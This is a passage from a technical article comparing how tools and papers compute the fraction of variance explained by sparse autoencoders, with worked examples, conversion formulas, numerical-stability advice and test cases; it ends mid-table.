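Overcomplete also has a function, `relative_avg_l2_loss`, which averages a relative error over the samples. If it divides the length of the residual by the length of the activation, as its name suggests, it returns 0.151 for dictionary A. The average ratio of the squared lengths is 0.032. In that case, subtracting the function's output from 1 would not give an FVE, even one with a zero baseline.

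### Reading an MSE from saev

The evaluation results in *Module saev* include the MSE, L0 and several counts of rarely or frequently active directions, but not explained variance. Computing the FVE from the MSE requires dividing by the variance of the activations, unless the preprocessing has already done this.

The package has an option to rescale all activations by one constant. Its documentation takes this step from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), where the average squared length of the rescaled activations equals d, the number of coordinates. If we compute the MSE on such activations and average over coordinates as well as tokens, it equals

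(Σ‖x − x̂‖² / N) / (Σ‖x‖² / N) = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²

where x and x̂ can be in the original units, because the rescaling constant cancels. The MSE is thus already an uncentred FVU. If the code subtracts the mean activation before choosing the constant, the MSE is a centred FVU instead. Summing over the coordinates makes either value d times larger.

However, according to a comment in the documentation, saev divides by the average length, rather than the root mean square length, over √d. The average length is smaller unless all activations have the same length, so the MSE is larger than the FVU. For dictionary A, the MSE would be 0.0145 instead of 0.0124 without centring, and 0.100 instead of 0.071 if the code subtracted the mean before measuring lengths.

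Both preprocessing options are on by default, and saev estimates the mean from 524,288 randomly chosen activations. But the training guide recommends switching both off because of a bug. Doing so leaves the MSE in the original squared units, so it could differ from an MSE computed with the defaults by several orders of magnitude, depending on the scale of the model's activations.

### SAEBench and the scores on Neuronpedia

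SAEBench influences published scores more than the other tools in the table do, because other papers run its evaluations and Neuronpedia shows its results for more than 200 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained these SAEs with another library, dictionary_learning, and evaluated them with SAEBench. Readers therefore can't tell which formula produced a score from the name of the training library.

In their main description of the metrics, Karvonen and colleagues measure reconstruction by the MSE or by the loss recovered, which is 0% for zeroed activations and 100% for the intact model. The same evaluation also outputs explained variance, which they do not define in that description.

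SAEBench came out in beta on 10 December 2024 and as version 1.0 in March 2025. StefanHex made his comparison after the beta and before version 1.0, since he used SAEBench's SAEs from Neuronpedia and called the SAEBench paper upcoming. When he redrew his plot with SAEBench's per-token formula, it matched Neuronpedia's, so the website used the same formula at the time.

He doesn't say in his comments whether the developers accepted his proposal to change the formula, or whether they kept the old metric under another name. For versions from 1.0 onwards, readers therefore need to check the code of the specific version to identify the formula.

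Later papers that use SAEBench describe its explained variance in ways that don't match the per-token formula:

- *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new training method and follows SAEBench's protocol, gives the pooled centred formula.
- Gupte and colleagues describe a ratio of variances, computed over tokens, which centres the residual.
- *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) defines the score in words, as the fraction of variance in the original activations that the reconstruction preserves.

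These descriptions are weak evidence that the code changed, because authors may assume that "explained variance" has its usual meaning, as Heimersheim first did, without checking how the tool calculates it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measures how well each SAEBench metric separates four SAE designs. A metric's signal-to-noise ratio is the standard deviation of the designs' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the fluctuations within each design over training. Explained variance and MSE both have a ratio of 14.2, the highest of any metric.

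The two ratios should be identical if explained variance is a pooled score on a fixed evaluation set. In that case

explained variance = 1 − MSE / V

where V is the variance of the activations, which is the same for every SAE and checkpoint. Dividing by V shrinks the differences between designs and the fluctuations by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A per-token FVE gives more weight to errors on tokens near the mean, so its signal-to-noise ratio would usually differ somewhat from that of the MSE.

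The matching values therefore suggest that a pooled formula was in use by 2026. But they don't rule out a per-token average, because Heimersheim found that the two scores are roughly proportional across SAEs at one layer, so their ratios could agree after rounding. The match also suggests that centring the residual makes little difference for these SAEs, if SAEBench centres it at all.

A direct check would be to re-evaluate, with a later version, an SAE that Neuronpedia scored during the beta. Karvonen and colleagues require all SAEBench metrics to be deterministic, so a different result on the same text would mean the calculation had changed. The check would be most sensitive for an SAE whose pooled and per-token FVEs differ widely.

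Explained variance is precise compared with most of SAEBench's other scores, whichever formula is used. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.4 for the change in the model's output distribution and 4.2 for sparse probing, which tests whether single directions can detect a concept. With some other metrics, choosing between SAEs from one checkpoint is close to choosing at random. A high ratio means the score reliably distinguishes the designs, but it doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

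### Definitions in papers

The next table covers nine papers. *Gemma Scope* is from 2024, when the conventions were still forming, and the others are from 2025 and 2026. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains a single SAE to work with different numbers of active directions. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from that layer's input. The last column gives dictionary A's score under each definition, or a range where the definition allows several calculations.

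| Paper | Baseline | Source of the mean | Tokens | Dimensions | Residual | Preprocessing or exclusions | Dictionary A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Mean | Not stated | Pooled | Summed | Whole | Rescaled for training | 0.929 |
| *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, 2025 | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | None stated | Unknown |
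| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, 2025 | Mean | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Centred | None stated | 0.900–0.992 |
| *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, 2025 | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Left to SAEBench | Whitening | Unknown |
| *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Mean | Not stated | Pooled | Summed | Centred | None stated | 0.976 |
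| *Aligned Training*, 2026 | Mean | Not stated | Pooled | Summed | Whole | None stated | 0.929 |
| Gupte and colleagues, 2026 | Mean | Not stated | Pooled | Not stated | Centred | None stated | 0.900 or 0.976 |
| *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, 2026 | Zero | None needed | Pooled | Summed | Whole | Massive activations excluded | 0.988 |
| Delisle and Tan, 2026 | Mean | Training data | Pooled | Summed | Whole | None stated | 0.929 if the training mean is (10, 0) |

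Gao and colleagues use a mean baseline and *The Geometric Wall* uses a zero baseline, which brings the total to eleven papers. Seven have a mean baseline, two have a zero baseline, and two report the score without a formula and rely on SAEBench. Of the seven with a mean baseline, four use the whole residual and three centre it, so the pooled centred FVE is the most common convention by only one paper.

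Only one of the seven definitions, Delisle and Tan's, specifies which data to use for the mean. None of the nine definitions in the table explicitly averages per-token ratios, although SAELens and SAEBench both did so in early 2025. Eleven papers are too few to estimate how common each convention is, especially since several use the same benchmark.

### What "Var" can mean

The formula in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* is

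FVU(x, x̂) = Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

This is ambiguous because x is a vector. A programmer has to decide which numbers to include in the variance and when to divide. Dictionary A shows how much these choices matter.

| Calculation of the variances | FVU | FVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over tokens for each coordinate, summed before dividing | 0.024 | 0.976 |
| Over tokens for each coordinate, with the ratios averaged | 0.100 | 0.900 |
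| Over all the numbers in the array at once | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| Over the coordinates of each token, with the ratios averaged | 0.008 | 0.992 |

The last calculation is the most literal if x stands for a single activation, but it measures something different from the others. It subtracts the average of each token's own coordinates, so an error that is the same in every coordinate doesn't affect the result. On token 1, dictionary A's residual is (1, 1), so its reconstruction gets a perfect score.

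Gupte and colleagues rule out the last two calculations by specifying that the variance is over tokens. The remaining ambiguity is whether to sum over coordinates before dividing. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* settles this too, with one sum over coordinates in the numerator and another in the denominator:

1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

The same paper defines the MSE without centring the residual, so an SAE can improve on one score but not the other. For example, removing dictionary A's constant error would reduce the MSE from 1.5 to 0.5 but leave the explained variance at 0.976.

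*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports the mean, standard deviation and percentiles of each metric. This formula gives only one explained variance for a set of activations, so these statistics must come from repeated calculations, perhaps over batches or training runs. If they come from batches, the reported mean is an average of batch scores, each computed using that batch's own mean activation, which readers could not tell from the formula alone.

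### Complete formulas and their remaining gaps

*Aligned Training* gives the table's most complete definition of the pooled centred FVE. It leaves only the source of the mean μ unspecified, which could matter because the SAEs are trained on The Pile but evaluated on OpenWebText. A mean computed on The Pile would slightly raise the scores.

The paper also reports the loss recovered, which uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline. Replacing activations with their mean usually increases the loss less than setting them to zero, so an SAE that always outputs the mean has an explained variance of 0 but usually a positive loss recovered. A score of 0.9 is therefore not equally good on the two metrics, even though a perfect reconstruction scores 1 on both.

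*Deep Latents, Long Memory* specifies every choice for an uncentred FVE. It removes the massive activations, then sums over all positions in 300 samples each from The Pile and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It calls the result by its customary name, explained variance, but gives the equation.

StefanHex's results for Pythia-70M show roughly how much a zero baseline raises the FVE of reasonably accurate reconstructions. He combined clustering with principal components at layer 4, using 4,096 learned vectors in total. With 100 principal components, the FVE was 0.902 with a zero baseline and 0.860 with a mean baseline. With 200 components, it was 0.940 and 0.914, respectively. In both cases the uncentred FVU was about 70% of the centred FVU, which agrees with the mean share of 0.30 implied by his plain clustering scores.

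### Scores without a formula

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* defines the metric as the fraction of variance "preserved", which could be read as Var(x̂)/Var(x). That ratio doesn't measure accuracy. Randomly reassigning the reconstructions to different tokens would leave their variance unchanged, although nearly all of them would then be wrong. The intended metric is almost certainly based on the residual, since the paper takes it from SAEBench, but the verbal definition doesn't mention the residual.

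When activations are whitened, it is especially important to know whether the score describes the whitened or the original activations. Whitening transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Pooled FVE in the whitened space is therefore the unweighted average of the FVEs along each principal component. For dictionary A, it is 0.633, compared with 0.929 in the original space.

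The paper's definition uses the original activations, so the SAE's output should be transformed back before scoring. Training on whitened data pushes an SAE to reproduce every component equally well, including those with little variance. This would probably reduce its pooled FVE in the original space, even if the SAE became more useful in other ways.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports the lowest scores among these papers. The scores come from SAEBench's core evaluation of SAEs and skip transcoders on Gemma 2 2B. A skip transcoder has a linear path from input to output in addition to its sparse directions.

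| Layer | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.5% | 67.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 17.0% | 72.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 20.9% | 81.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 22 | 21.6% | 73.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Inserting the SAE raises the language model's loss by only 1.1%, even though an FVE of 16.5% would suggest the SAE is nearly useless. This may be because the loss doesn't depend much on any single layer's output, so even a poor replacement does little damage. Or the formula may have made the FVE misleadingly low. The paper appeared in January 2025, when SAEBench still averaged per-token ratios, and a few tokens near the mean can sharply lower such an average. With a pooled formula, large errors on a few massive activations could also sharply lower the FVE. The published numbers aren't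 enough to tell which explanation is right.

The skip transcoder's advantage is more than 50 percentage points at every layer, and its loss is lower too, so it probably does predict the layer's output better. But the score measures the whole model, including the linear path, which can explain variance without using any sparse directions. Whichever formula SAEBench used, a constant baseline can't separate the dictionary's contribution from the linear path's. That would require comparing the skip transcoder with the best linear prediction from the same input.

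## Deciding whether two reported numbers can be compared

Dictionary A scores from 0.725 to 0.988, depending on the convention. The last column lists what a reader needs to convert each score to the pooled centred FVE. For the separate batch means, tokens 1 and 3 form one batch and tokens 2 and 4 the other.

| Convention | Dictionary A | Needed for conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token, mean baseline | 0.725 | Every token's score and its distance from the mean |
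| Pooled, separate batch means | 0.824 | The share of the variance between batches, s |
| Per-dimension | 0.873 | Every coordinate's score and variance |
| Pooled, mean baseline (pooled centred) | 0.929 | Nothing |
| Per-token, zero baseline | 0.968 | Every token's score and squared length, and m |
| Centred residual | 0.976 | The size of the mean residual |
| Pooled, zero baseline | 0.988 | The mean share m |

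### Conversions that need one number

Two of these conversions are exact and need only one number about the activations:

centred FVU = uncentred FVU / (1 − m)

centred FVU = batch-centred FVU × (1 − s)

For dictionary A, the two formulas give 0.0124 / (1 − 0.826) = 0.071 and 0.176 × (1 − 0.595) = 0.071. The second formula assumes that the code summed over all batches before dividing.

You can measure m and s by running the language model on the same text, even if the SAE was never released. For s, you also need to know how the batches were formed.

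The first formula works well on real data. StefanHex logged zero-baseline and mean-baseline scores for 40 reconstructions of Pythia-70M activations, 20 at each of two layers. Some reconstructions used clustering alone, and others used principal components followed by clustering. If we compute m from the first run at each layer and use it to convert the other 19 zero-baseline scores at that layer, the results match the logged mean-baseline scores to within 0.0002.

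Rounding can make the conversion imprecise when m is large. An uncentred FVE published as 0.97 could be anything from 0.965 to 0.975. With m = 0.9, the centred FVE is then between 0.65 and 0.75, which is too wide a range for most comparisons.

A shared reference SAE can replace m. If two papers score the same released SAE on the same data and their formulas differ only in the denominator, the ratio of the two FVUs they report for it is the conversion factor for all their other SAEs. Such references are common. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) starts from Bloom's and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and several SAEBench SAEs.

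Correcting for a centred residual also takes only one number, but this one depends on the SAE. It is the squared length of the mean residual divided by the variance of the activations, and adding it to the unexplained fraction restores the error that centring removed. For dictionary A, this gives 2/84 + 4/84 = 6/84. A reader who has neither the SAE nor its mean residual can't make this correction.

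Even without the missing number, we know the direction of the difference. The pooled centred FVE can't exceed the pooled uncentred FVE or the centred-residual score, and it can't be lower than the pooled score with separate batch means. If one paper reports a pooled centred FVE of 0.90 and another reports an uncentred FVE of 0.88 on the same activations, the first SAE's uncentred FVE must be at least 0.90, so it has the lower squared error whatever m is.

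### Scores that can't be converted

To calculate the pooled score from a published per-token or per-dimension score, a reader needs the individual ratios and their weights, which there is little reason to include in a paper.

The per-dimension average alone barely constrains the pooled score. With 768 coordinates, a per-dimension FVU of 0.1 is compatible with a pooled FVU of almost 0 if all the error is in a coordinate with hardly any variance, and of nearly 77 if all the error is in a coordinate with nearly all the variance. Real SAEs are nowhere near these extremes.

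For per-token scores, an approximate conversion is possible when someone has computed both scores for a similar SAE at the same layer.

### When the ranking survives

Often a reader only wants to know which of two SAEs reconstructs better. If the numerator is the pooled squared error and the denominator depends only on the data, every convention ranks the two SAEs the same way on the same tokens. The mean baseline, the zero baseline, a training-set mean and separate batch means all meet this condition. A baseline equal to the decoder bias doesn't, because each SAE has its own decoder bias and therefore its own denominator.

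The relative difference between two errors is also the same under all of these conventions. If one SAE has 25% less squared error than another, its FVU is 25% lower.

The order can change with other numerators or other ways of averaging. For example, dictionary B might reconstruct the same four tokens with residuals (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). It reconstructs the two tokens near the mean perfectly, but does worse than dictionary A on the two distant ones.

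| Convention | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, mean baseline | 0.929 | 0.905 | A |
| Pooled, zero baseline | 0.988 | 0.983 | A |
| Pooled, separate batch means | 0.824 | 0.765 | A |
| Centred residual | 0.976 | 0.905 | A |
| Per-token, zero baseline | 0.968 | 0.946 | A |
| Per-token, mean baseline | 0.725 | 0.950 | B |
| Per-dimension | 0.873 | 0.946 | B |

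Dictionary B scores higher per token because A's small errors on tokens 3 and 4 count ten times as much as its errors on tokens 1 and 2. A zero baseline removes this effect, since tokens 3 and 4 are far from the origin, and A scores higher again. B scores higher per dimension because it makes no error in the second coordinate, which has only 12% of the variance but half the weight.

Centring the residuals widens A's lead here because it removes A's constant error, and B has none. It can also reverse a ranking. If the first coordinate of all of A's residuals were 1.3 instead of 1, A's total squared error would be 8.76, more than B's 8. A's pooled score would be 0.896, below B's 0.905, but its centred-residual score would still be 0.976, above B's 0.905.

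If one SAE has a smaller squared error than another on every token, it has both a higher pooled score and a higher per-token score. Similarly, an SAE with a smaller squared error on every coordinate has a higher per-dimension score. With thousands of tokens, one SAE rarely has the smaller error on all of them, but an SAE that reduces the error by a similar factor on almost every token comes close.

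### Two papers in hand

A reader who wants to compare scores from two papers can work through the following steps.

1. Check that both papers scored the same activations. The model, the layer and the place within the layer have to match. The text, the context length, any rescaling and the treatment of massive activations should match too. If the model or layer differs, no conversion will show which training method is better, because one set of activations may simply be easier to reconstruct.
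2. Compare the L0 values. If they differ much, look for a curve of FVE against L0 and read off both SAEs at the same point. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs over a range of L0 from 20 to 200 for this reason.
3. Find the formula, not just its name. If a paper relied on a library, this means reading the code of the version it used.
4. If only the denominators differ, convert one score with m, s or a shared reference SAE.
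5. If the numerators or the averaging differ, see whether the known direction of the difference settles the question. Otherwise, score both SAEs again with one piece of code.
6. Compare the remaining gap with the rounding of the published numbers and the noise in the score.

StefanHex's first comparison of clustering with SAEs is a good test case. He compared a score of 0.804 for 4,096 clusters at layer 4 of Pythia-70M with Neuronpedia's scores for SAEs at the same layer. Both evaluations used OpenWebText with 128-token contexts, so there is no obvious problem at the first step. But L0 is 1 for clustering and more than 100 for some SAEs, so the clustering score has to be compared with the whole curve of SAE scores across L0 values, not with a single score.

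With m = 0.30, his zero-baseline score converts to a centred FVE of 0.720. But Neuronpedia's per-token scores can't be converted to pooled scores, and they don't give an upper or lower bound on them either. The published numbers therefore couldn't show whether the SAEs beat clustering, so the SAEs had to be rescored. On the new scores, the better SAEs beat clustering.

Adam Karvonen, one of SAEBench's developers, had instead suggested loading the cluster centres into SAEBench's code as if they were an SAE. The code then applies the same formula to both methods, so nobody needs to know what the formula is.

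The mean share can also help identify which data someone used. When Josh Engels tried to reproduce the clustering result, he got 60%, or 72% with the zero baseline. These two numbers imply a mean share of 1 − 0.28/0.40 = 0.30, which fits layer 4 but not layer 3, where it is 0.22. If he used layer 4, the comparable figure from StefanHex is 72–75%. The baseline can't explain that difference of 12–15 points, but the number of clusters or the amount of training data might.

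### Gaps between SAE designs

Papers often present a new SAE design as progress because it reconstructs better at the same L0. The differences between designs can be small compared with the effect of the convention used to compute variance explained. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation separately, explain two percentage points less variance on Gemma 2 2B at matched sparsity, but reduce a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05. Absorption occurs when a direction for a general concept fails to activate on some tokens where it should, because a more specific direction is active.

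Even a modest mean share m can hide a two-point difference in FVE. Suppose an ordinary SAE has a centred FVE of 0.80 and a Matryoshka SAE has 0.78. If m = 0.1 and a paper uses a zero baseline for the Matryoshka SAE only, its score becomes 0.802 and it seems slightly better. The effect shrinks as reconstructions improve. At layer 3 in StefanHex's logs, the zero baseline adds 3.2 points for 4,096 clusters, but only 0.7 points for the more accurate reconstructions from 200 principal components and about 16,000 clusters.

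Some differences that researchers care about are smaller still. Yin and colleagues replace an SAE's fixed activation function with a trainable one, which adds 20 parameters, and then fine-tune the SAE. Before fine-tuning, their copies of two types of SAE have reconstruction errors within 1–3% of the originals'. For an SAE with an FVU of 0.2, this is 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of FVE. They compare each new SAE with the one it came from, so their claim of better reconstruction doesn't depend on conventions the way a comparison across papers would.

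Cut-offs are more sensitive to the choice of convention, because they depend on the score's actual value. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) keeps SAEs for its main experiments if they explain more than 85% of the variance on held-out activations. Dictionary A would pass this cut-off under five of the seven conventions. If the mean share is 0.30, SAEs with a centred FVE as low as 0.79 would pass a cut-off of 0.85 on the uncentred score.

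The gap between architectures also depends on L0. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK performing best and the standard ReLU SAE worst. Between 100 and 500, most architectures performed about equally well. They measured loss recovered rather than variance explained, but the result suggests that a mismatch in L0 can matter as much as the choice of architecture.

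### Noise in explained variance

David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shows how small a gap the score can detect when the code stays the same. The audit trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested parts each training step used. It trained each of them from three random seeds and scored them repeatedly during training. It then split the variation in each metric into three parts:

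| Source of variation | Share for explained variance |
| --- | --- |
| Differences between the four variants | 39% |
| Differences between seeds of one variant | 0% (rounded) |
| Changes between checkpoints of one training run | 61% |

A share above 20% for the variants would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Only seven of the 34 metrics passed this test. Explained variance also ranked the four variants in the same order for all three seeds. The 61% probably overstates the noise, because the SAEs were still improving and the calculation counts this improvement as variation between checkpoints.

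The signal-to-noise ratio of 14.2 for explained variance comes from the audit's other set of SAEs, which compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The audit doesn't give the fluctuations in percentage points, but if the designs' average scores had a standard deviation of two points, the fluctuations would be about 0.14 points. A two-point gap between designs would then be easy to detect if the same code computed both scores, but switching to a zero baseline could create or hide a gap of that size. Averaging over more seeds wouldn't help, because the convention shifts every score in the same direction.

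The audit evaluated fixed SAEs five times with different random seeds but doesn't report how much explained variance changed between runs, so we don't know how much it varies with the sample of text. The audit also compared nine scores from its pipeline with SAEBench's published results for one Gemma Scope SAE, but explained variance wasn't among them. The variance shares for explained variance and MSE are identical to two decimal places, which again suggests a pooled formula.

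Evaluation choices can matter more than SAE design for other metrics too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* studies automated interpretability scores, for which one language model describes what a direction responds to and another grades the description. Across four such metrics and two models, changing the evaluation method affected scores more than changing the SAE architecture did.

Even a reliable difference in explained variance may not show which SAE is more useful. For every seed in Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, the variant with one nested part explained more variance than the variant with two, but did worse on a probing test that used five directions. The conflict was sharper in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which evaluates SAEs on artificial activations made from known directions. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select directions one after another, explained the most variance but recovered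 the true directions poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best despite their poor explained variance.

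## Computing, testing and reporting the score

Code can compute the pooled centred FVE in one pass over text held out from the SAE's training. The centring identity, Σ‖x − μ‖² = Σ‖x‖² − N‖μ‖², means the code doesn't need the mean until it has read all the data. It keeps four running totals and computes the FVE from them at the end.

```
N = 0;  sum_x = zeros(d);  sum_sq = 0;  sum_err = 0     # 64-bit

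for text in held_out_batches:
    x = activations(text)            # one row per token, d columns
    x = x[tokens_to_score]           # drop padding and exclusions
    x_hat = sae(x)
    convert x and x_hat to 64-bit

    N       += number of rows in x
    sum_x   += sum of x over rows
    sum_sq  += sum of x**2 over rows and columns
    sum_err += sum of (x - x_hat)**2 over rows and columns

mean_part = dot(sum_x, sum_x) / N    # this is N‖μ‖²
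FVE = 1 - sum_err / (sum_sq - mean_part)
m   = mean_part / sum_sq
```

For the four tokens and dictionary A, the totals are 4, (40, 0), 484 and 6. The part of 484 due to the mean is 1,600/4 = 400, which leaves 84. The FVE is therefore 1 − 6/84 = 0.929, and m is 0.826.

### Losing digits in the subtraction

The weak point of this method is the subtraction in the denominator. If the two totals agree in most of their digits, those digits cancel and the difference is mostly rounding error. Single-precision (32-bit) numbers hold 7–8 decimal digits and double-precision (64-bit) numbers hold 15–16, as Schubert and Gertz (2018) explain in *Numerically Stable Parallel Computation of (Co-)Variance*. The bfloat16 format, in which many language models run, holds only two or three.

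Suppose we add 20,000 to the first coordinate of the four activations and their reconstructions. The variation around the mean is still 84, but it is now the difference between 1,601,600,484 and 1,601,600,400. Single-precision numbers of this size are 128 apart. Rounding both totals to the nearest available number gives a difference of 128, and the FVE becomes 0.953. If we add 30,000 instead, both totals round to the same number and the denominator is zero. The computed difference can also be negative, which makes the FVE greater than 1.

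*Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance* (Chan, Golub and Leveque, 1983) gives an error bound for the one-pass formula that grows with the square of a condition number. In SAE notation, this square is Σ‖x‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖² = 1/(1 − m). With m = 0.9, an error in Σ‖x‖² is therefore ten times as large relative to the denominator. In single precision, one rounding changes a number by at most 0.000006%, so ten times that is harmless, although errors can build up over many additions. In bfloat16, one rounding can change the total by 0.4% and the denominator by 4%. A bfloat16 total also stops growing when the additions are too small to change it, which happens at 256 if it grows by 1 at a time.

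The simplest remedy is to keep the totals in 64-bit arithmetic, which adds little overhead because there are so few of them. The code should convert the values before subtracting or squaring them. This conversion can't restore digits that the language model or SAE has already rounded away, so the number format they ran in is worth reporting.

Some hardware doesn't support 64-bit arithmetic. There are three alternatives:

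- Subtract a fixed vector from every activation before adding to `sum_x` and `sum_sq`. Chan and colleagues show that even a randomly chosen data point works well, with an expected value of 2 for the squared condition number. The decoder bias is also a reasonable choice. Using it as the baseline would change the score, but using it as a shift only affects rounding.
- Make a second pass. Compute μ first, then add up ‖x − μ‖² directly. This avoids the cancellation but requires storing the activations or running the language model twice.
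- Use Welford's method, which updates the mean and the sum of squared distances with each new token. A version for whole batches merges two sets of tokens, A and B, with

S = S_A + S_B + (n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where n is the number of tokens in a set, μ its mean and S its sum of squared distances from that mean. For the batches {1, 3} and {2, 4}, this gives 17 + 17 + 1 × 50 = 84. The last term restores the variance between batches, and nothing cancels because all three terms are positive or zero. The formula also works for combining totals from several processors.

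Built-in variance functions can use the unstable formula. Schubert and Gertz found it in PostgreSQL 10.2 and Apache Spark's MLlib 2.2.1, while NumPy 1.14.1 used two passes.

### Tests with known answers

Three artificial reconstructions have scores that we know in advance. A perfect copy of the activations should score 1, the mean activation should score 0, and the zero vector should score −m/(1 − m), which is −4.76 on the four tokens. The last two results also identify the convention that a piece of code uses:

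| Convention in the code | Score of the mean | Score of zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled centred (correct) | 0 | −4.76 |
| Pooled, zero baseline | 0.826 | 0 |
| Per-token, zero baseline | 0.451 | 0 |
| Pooled, separate batch means, {1, 3} and {2, 4} | −1.47 | −13.2 |
| Per-token, mean baseline | 0 | −26.3 |
| Per-dimension | 0 | −2.70 |
| Centred residual | 0 | 0 |

Using the mean activation as every reconstruction gives a score of 0 under four of these conventions, so using all zeros is a more informative test. If either constant reconstruction causes a division by zero, the code has probably swapped the activations and reconstructions.

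All the conventions in the table give a perfect copy a score of 1, so that test detects other mistakes. It works best if you replace the SAE with a function that returns its input and leave the rest of the code unchanged. A score below 1 then means that the activations and reconstructions went through different steps. For example, the code may have rescaled only one of them, or removed padding from only one, so that their rows no longer match.

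The next tests change the data in ways that shouldn't affect the score. They should use saved activations and reconstructions, because shuffling the text would change the activations.

| Change | The score moves if the code |
| --- | --- |
| Use a different batch size | Subtracts batch means or averages batch scores |
| Shuffle the tokens | Does either of these, or uses a running mean |
| Rotate x and x̂ by the same random rotation | Averages scores over coordinates, or subtracts one mean from the whole array |
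| Add the same large vector to x and x̂ | Uses a zero baseline or loses digits |

With 64-bit totals, the scores should agree to many decimal places but not exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. A centred-residual score and a per-token score with a fixed mean both pass all four of these tests and fail only the zero-vector test.

If the saved data pass but the score still changes when you rerun the whole evaluation with another batch size, the SAE may be the cause. During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest weights across a whole batch, so each reconstruction depends on the other tokens in the batch. For evaluation, it should use a fixed threshold instead. *SAE Bench*, the software page for SAEBench, also recommends using the same batch size for all SAEs in a comparison, because some of its evaluations give slightly different results when the batch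 size changes.

### Which tokens to score, and in which units

Correct code can still give a misleading score if it includes the wrong tokens. Padding tokens, which fill up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, should never count. Suppose the four-token text has four padding tokens with activation (0, 0), and the SAE reconstructs them perfectly. The squared error is still 6, but the denominator rises from 84 to 284 because the padding activations lie far from the others, so the FVE rises from 0.929 to 0.979.

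It is less clear whether to score the special token at the beginning of a text. This token often has a massive activation, and if the SAE's training data left it out, its error can dominate the total. As with other massive activations, it is better to pool the remaining tokens and report this one separately. Removing the token from the model's input does not have the same effect, because the first ordinary token may then have the massive activation instead.

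A report should also state the dataset and context length, because Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs did much worse on texts longer than their training context. It helps to say whether each context holds part of one document or several short documents joined together.

Many SAEs work on rescaled activations. Multiplying every activation vector by the same constant leaves the pooled centred FVE unchanged, but dividing each vector by its own length, standardising the coordinates and whitening all change it. After any of these three, the main score should use reconstructions converted back to the original units.

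### Naming the target

Some SAEs don't reconstruct the activation itself. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the observation that much of a layer's activation is predictable from an earlier layer. They choose several layers and fit an affine map, a matrix A plus a constant vector c, from each chosen layer to the next. They then train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder, which is the part the map doesn't predict:

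t = y − (A x + c)

where x is the activation at the earlier layer and y the activation at the later one. To reconstruct y, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and add the SAE's output: ŷ = A x̂ + c + t̂. The result is a residualized SAE, or ReSAE.

A ReSAE therefore has two scores, one for t and one for y. Poduval and colleagues report both for Pythia-1.4B at four sparsity levels, from 40 to 320 active directions per SAE.

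| SAE and target | Explained variance |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary SAE, activation | 0.823–0.902 |
| ReSAE, activation | 0.780–0.864 |
| ReSAE, remainder | 0.696–0.832 |

Anyone who compared the last row with the first would overestimate how much worse ReSAEs reconstruct the activation. The error can also go the other way. If the map received the true earlier activation, the error in ŷ would equal the error in t̂, and

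FVU for y = (1 − R²) × FVU for t

where R² is the fraction of the variance of y that the map explains. With R² = 0.8, an SAE that explains 70% of the remainder would have an FVE of 0.94 for the activation, and one with no active directions would have 0.8. Actual ReSAEs don't get this much help, because errors in x̂ pass through the map and add to the error at the next layer.

The L0 needs the same care, because the reconstruction at the fourth layer depends on the SAEs at all four layers. With 40 active directions in each, it uses 160 directions, compared with 40 for an ordinary SAE at that layer.

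ReSAEs explain less variance but can still be better replacements for the activations than ordinary SAEs. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers, computing each replacement from the original activations, the language model's loss was lower with ReSAEs at every sparsity level. When they instead computed later replacements from activations that earlier ones had already changed, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active directions, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or more.

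### Separate or combined scores for crosscoders

A crosscoder has a separate target at each of its layers. Concatenating the layers into one long vector gives a single FVE, which is the average of the layers' scores weighted by their variance. Suppose three layers have these values:

| Layer | Variance | FVE | FVE after improving the first layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
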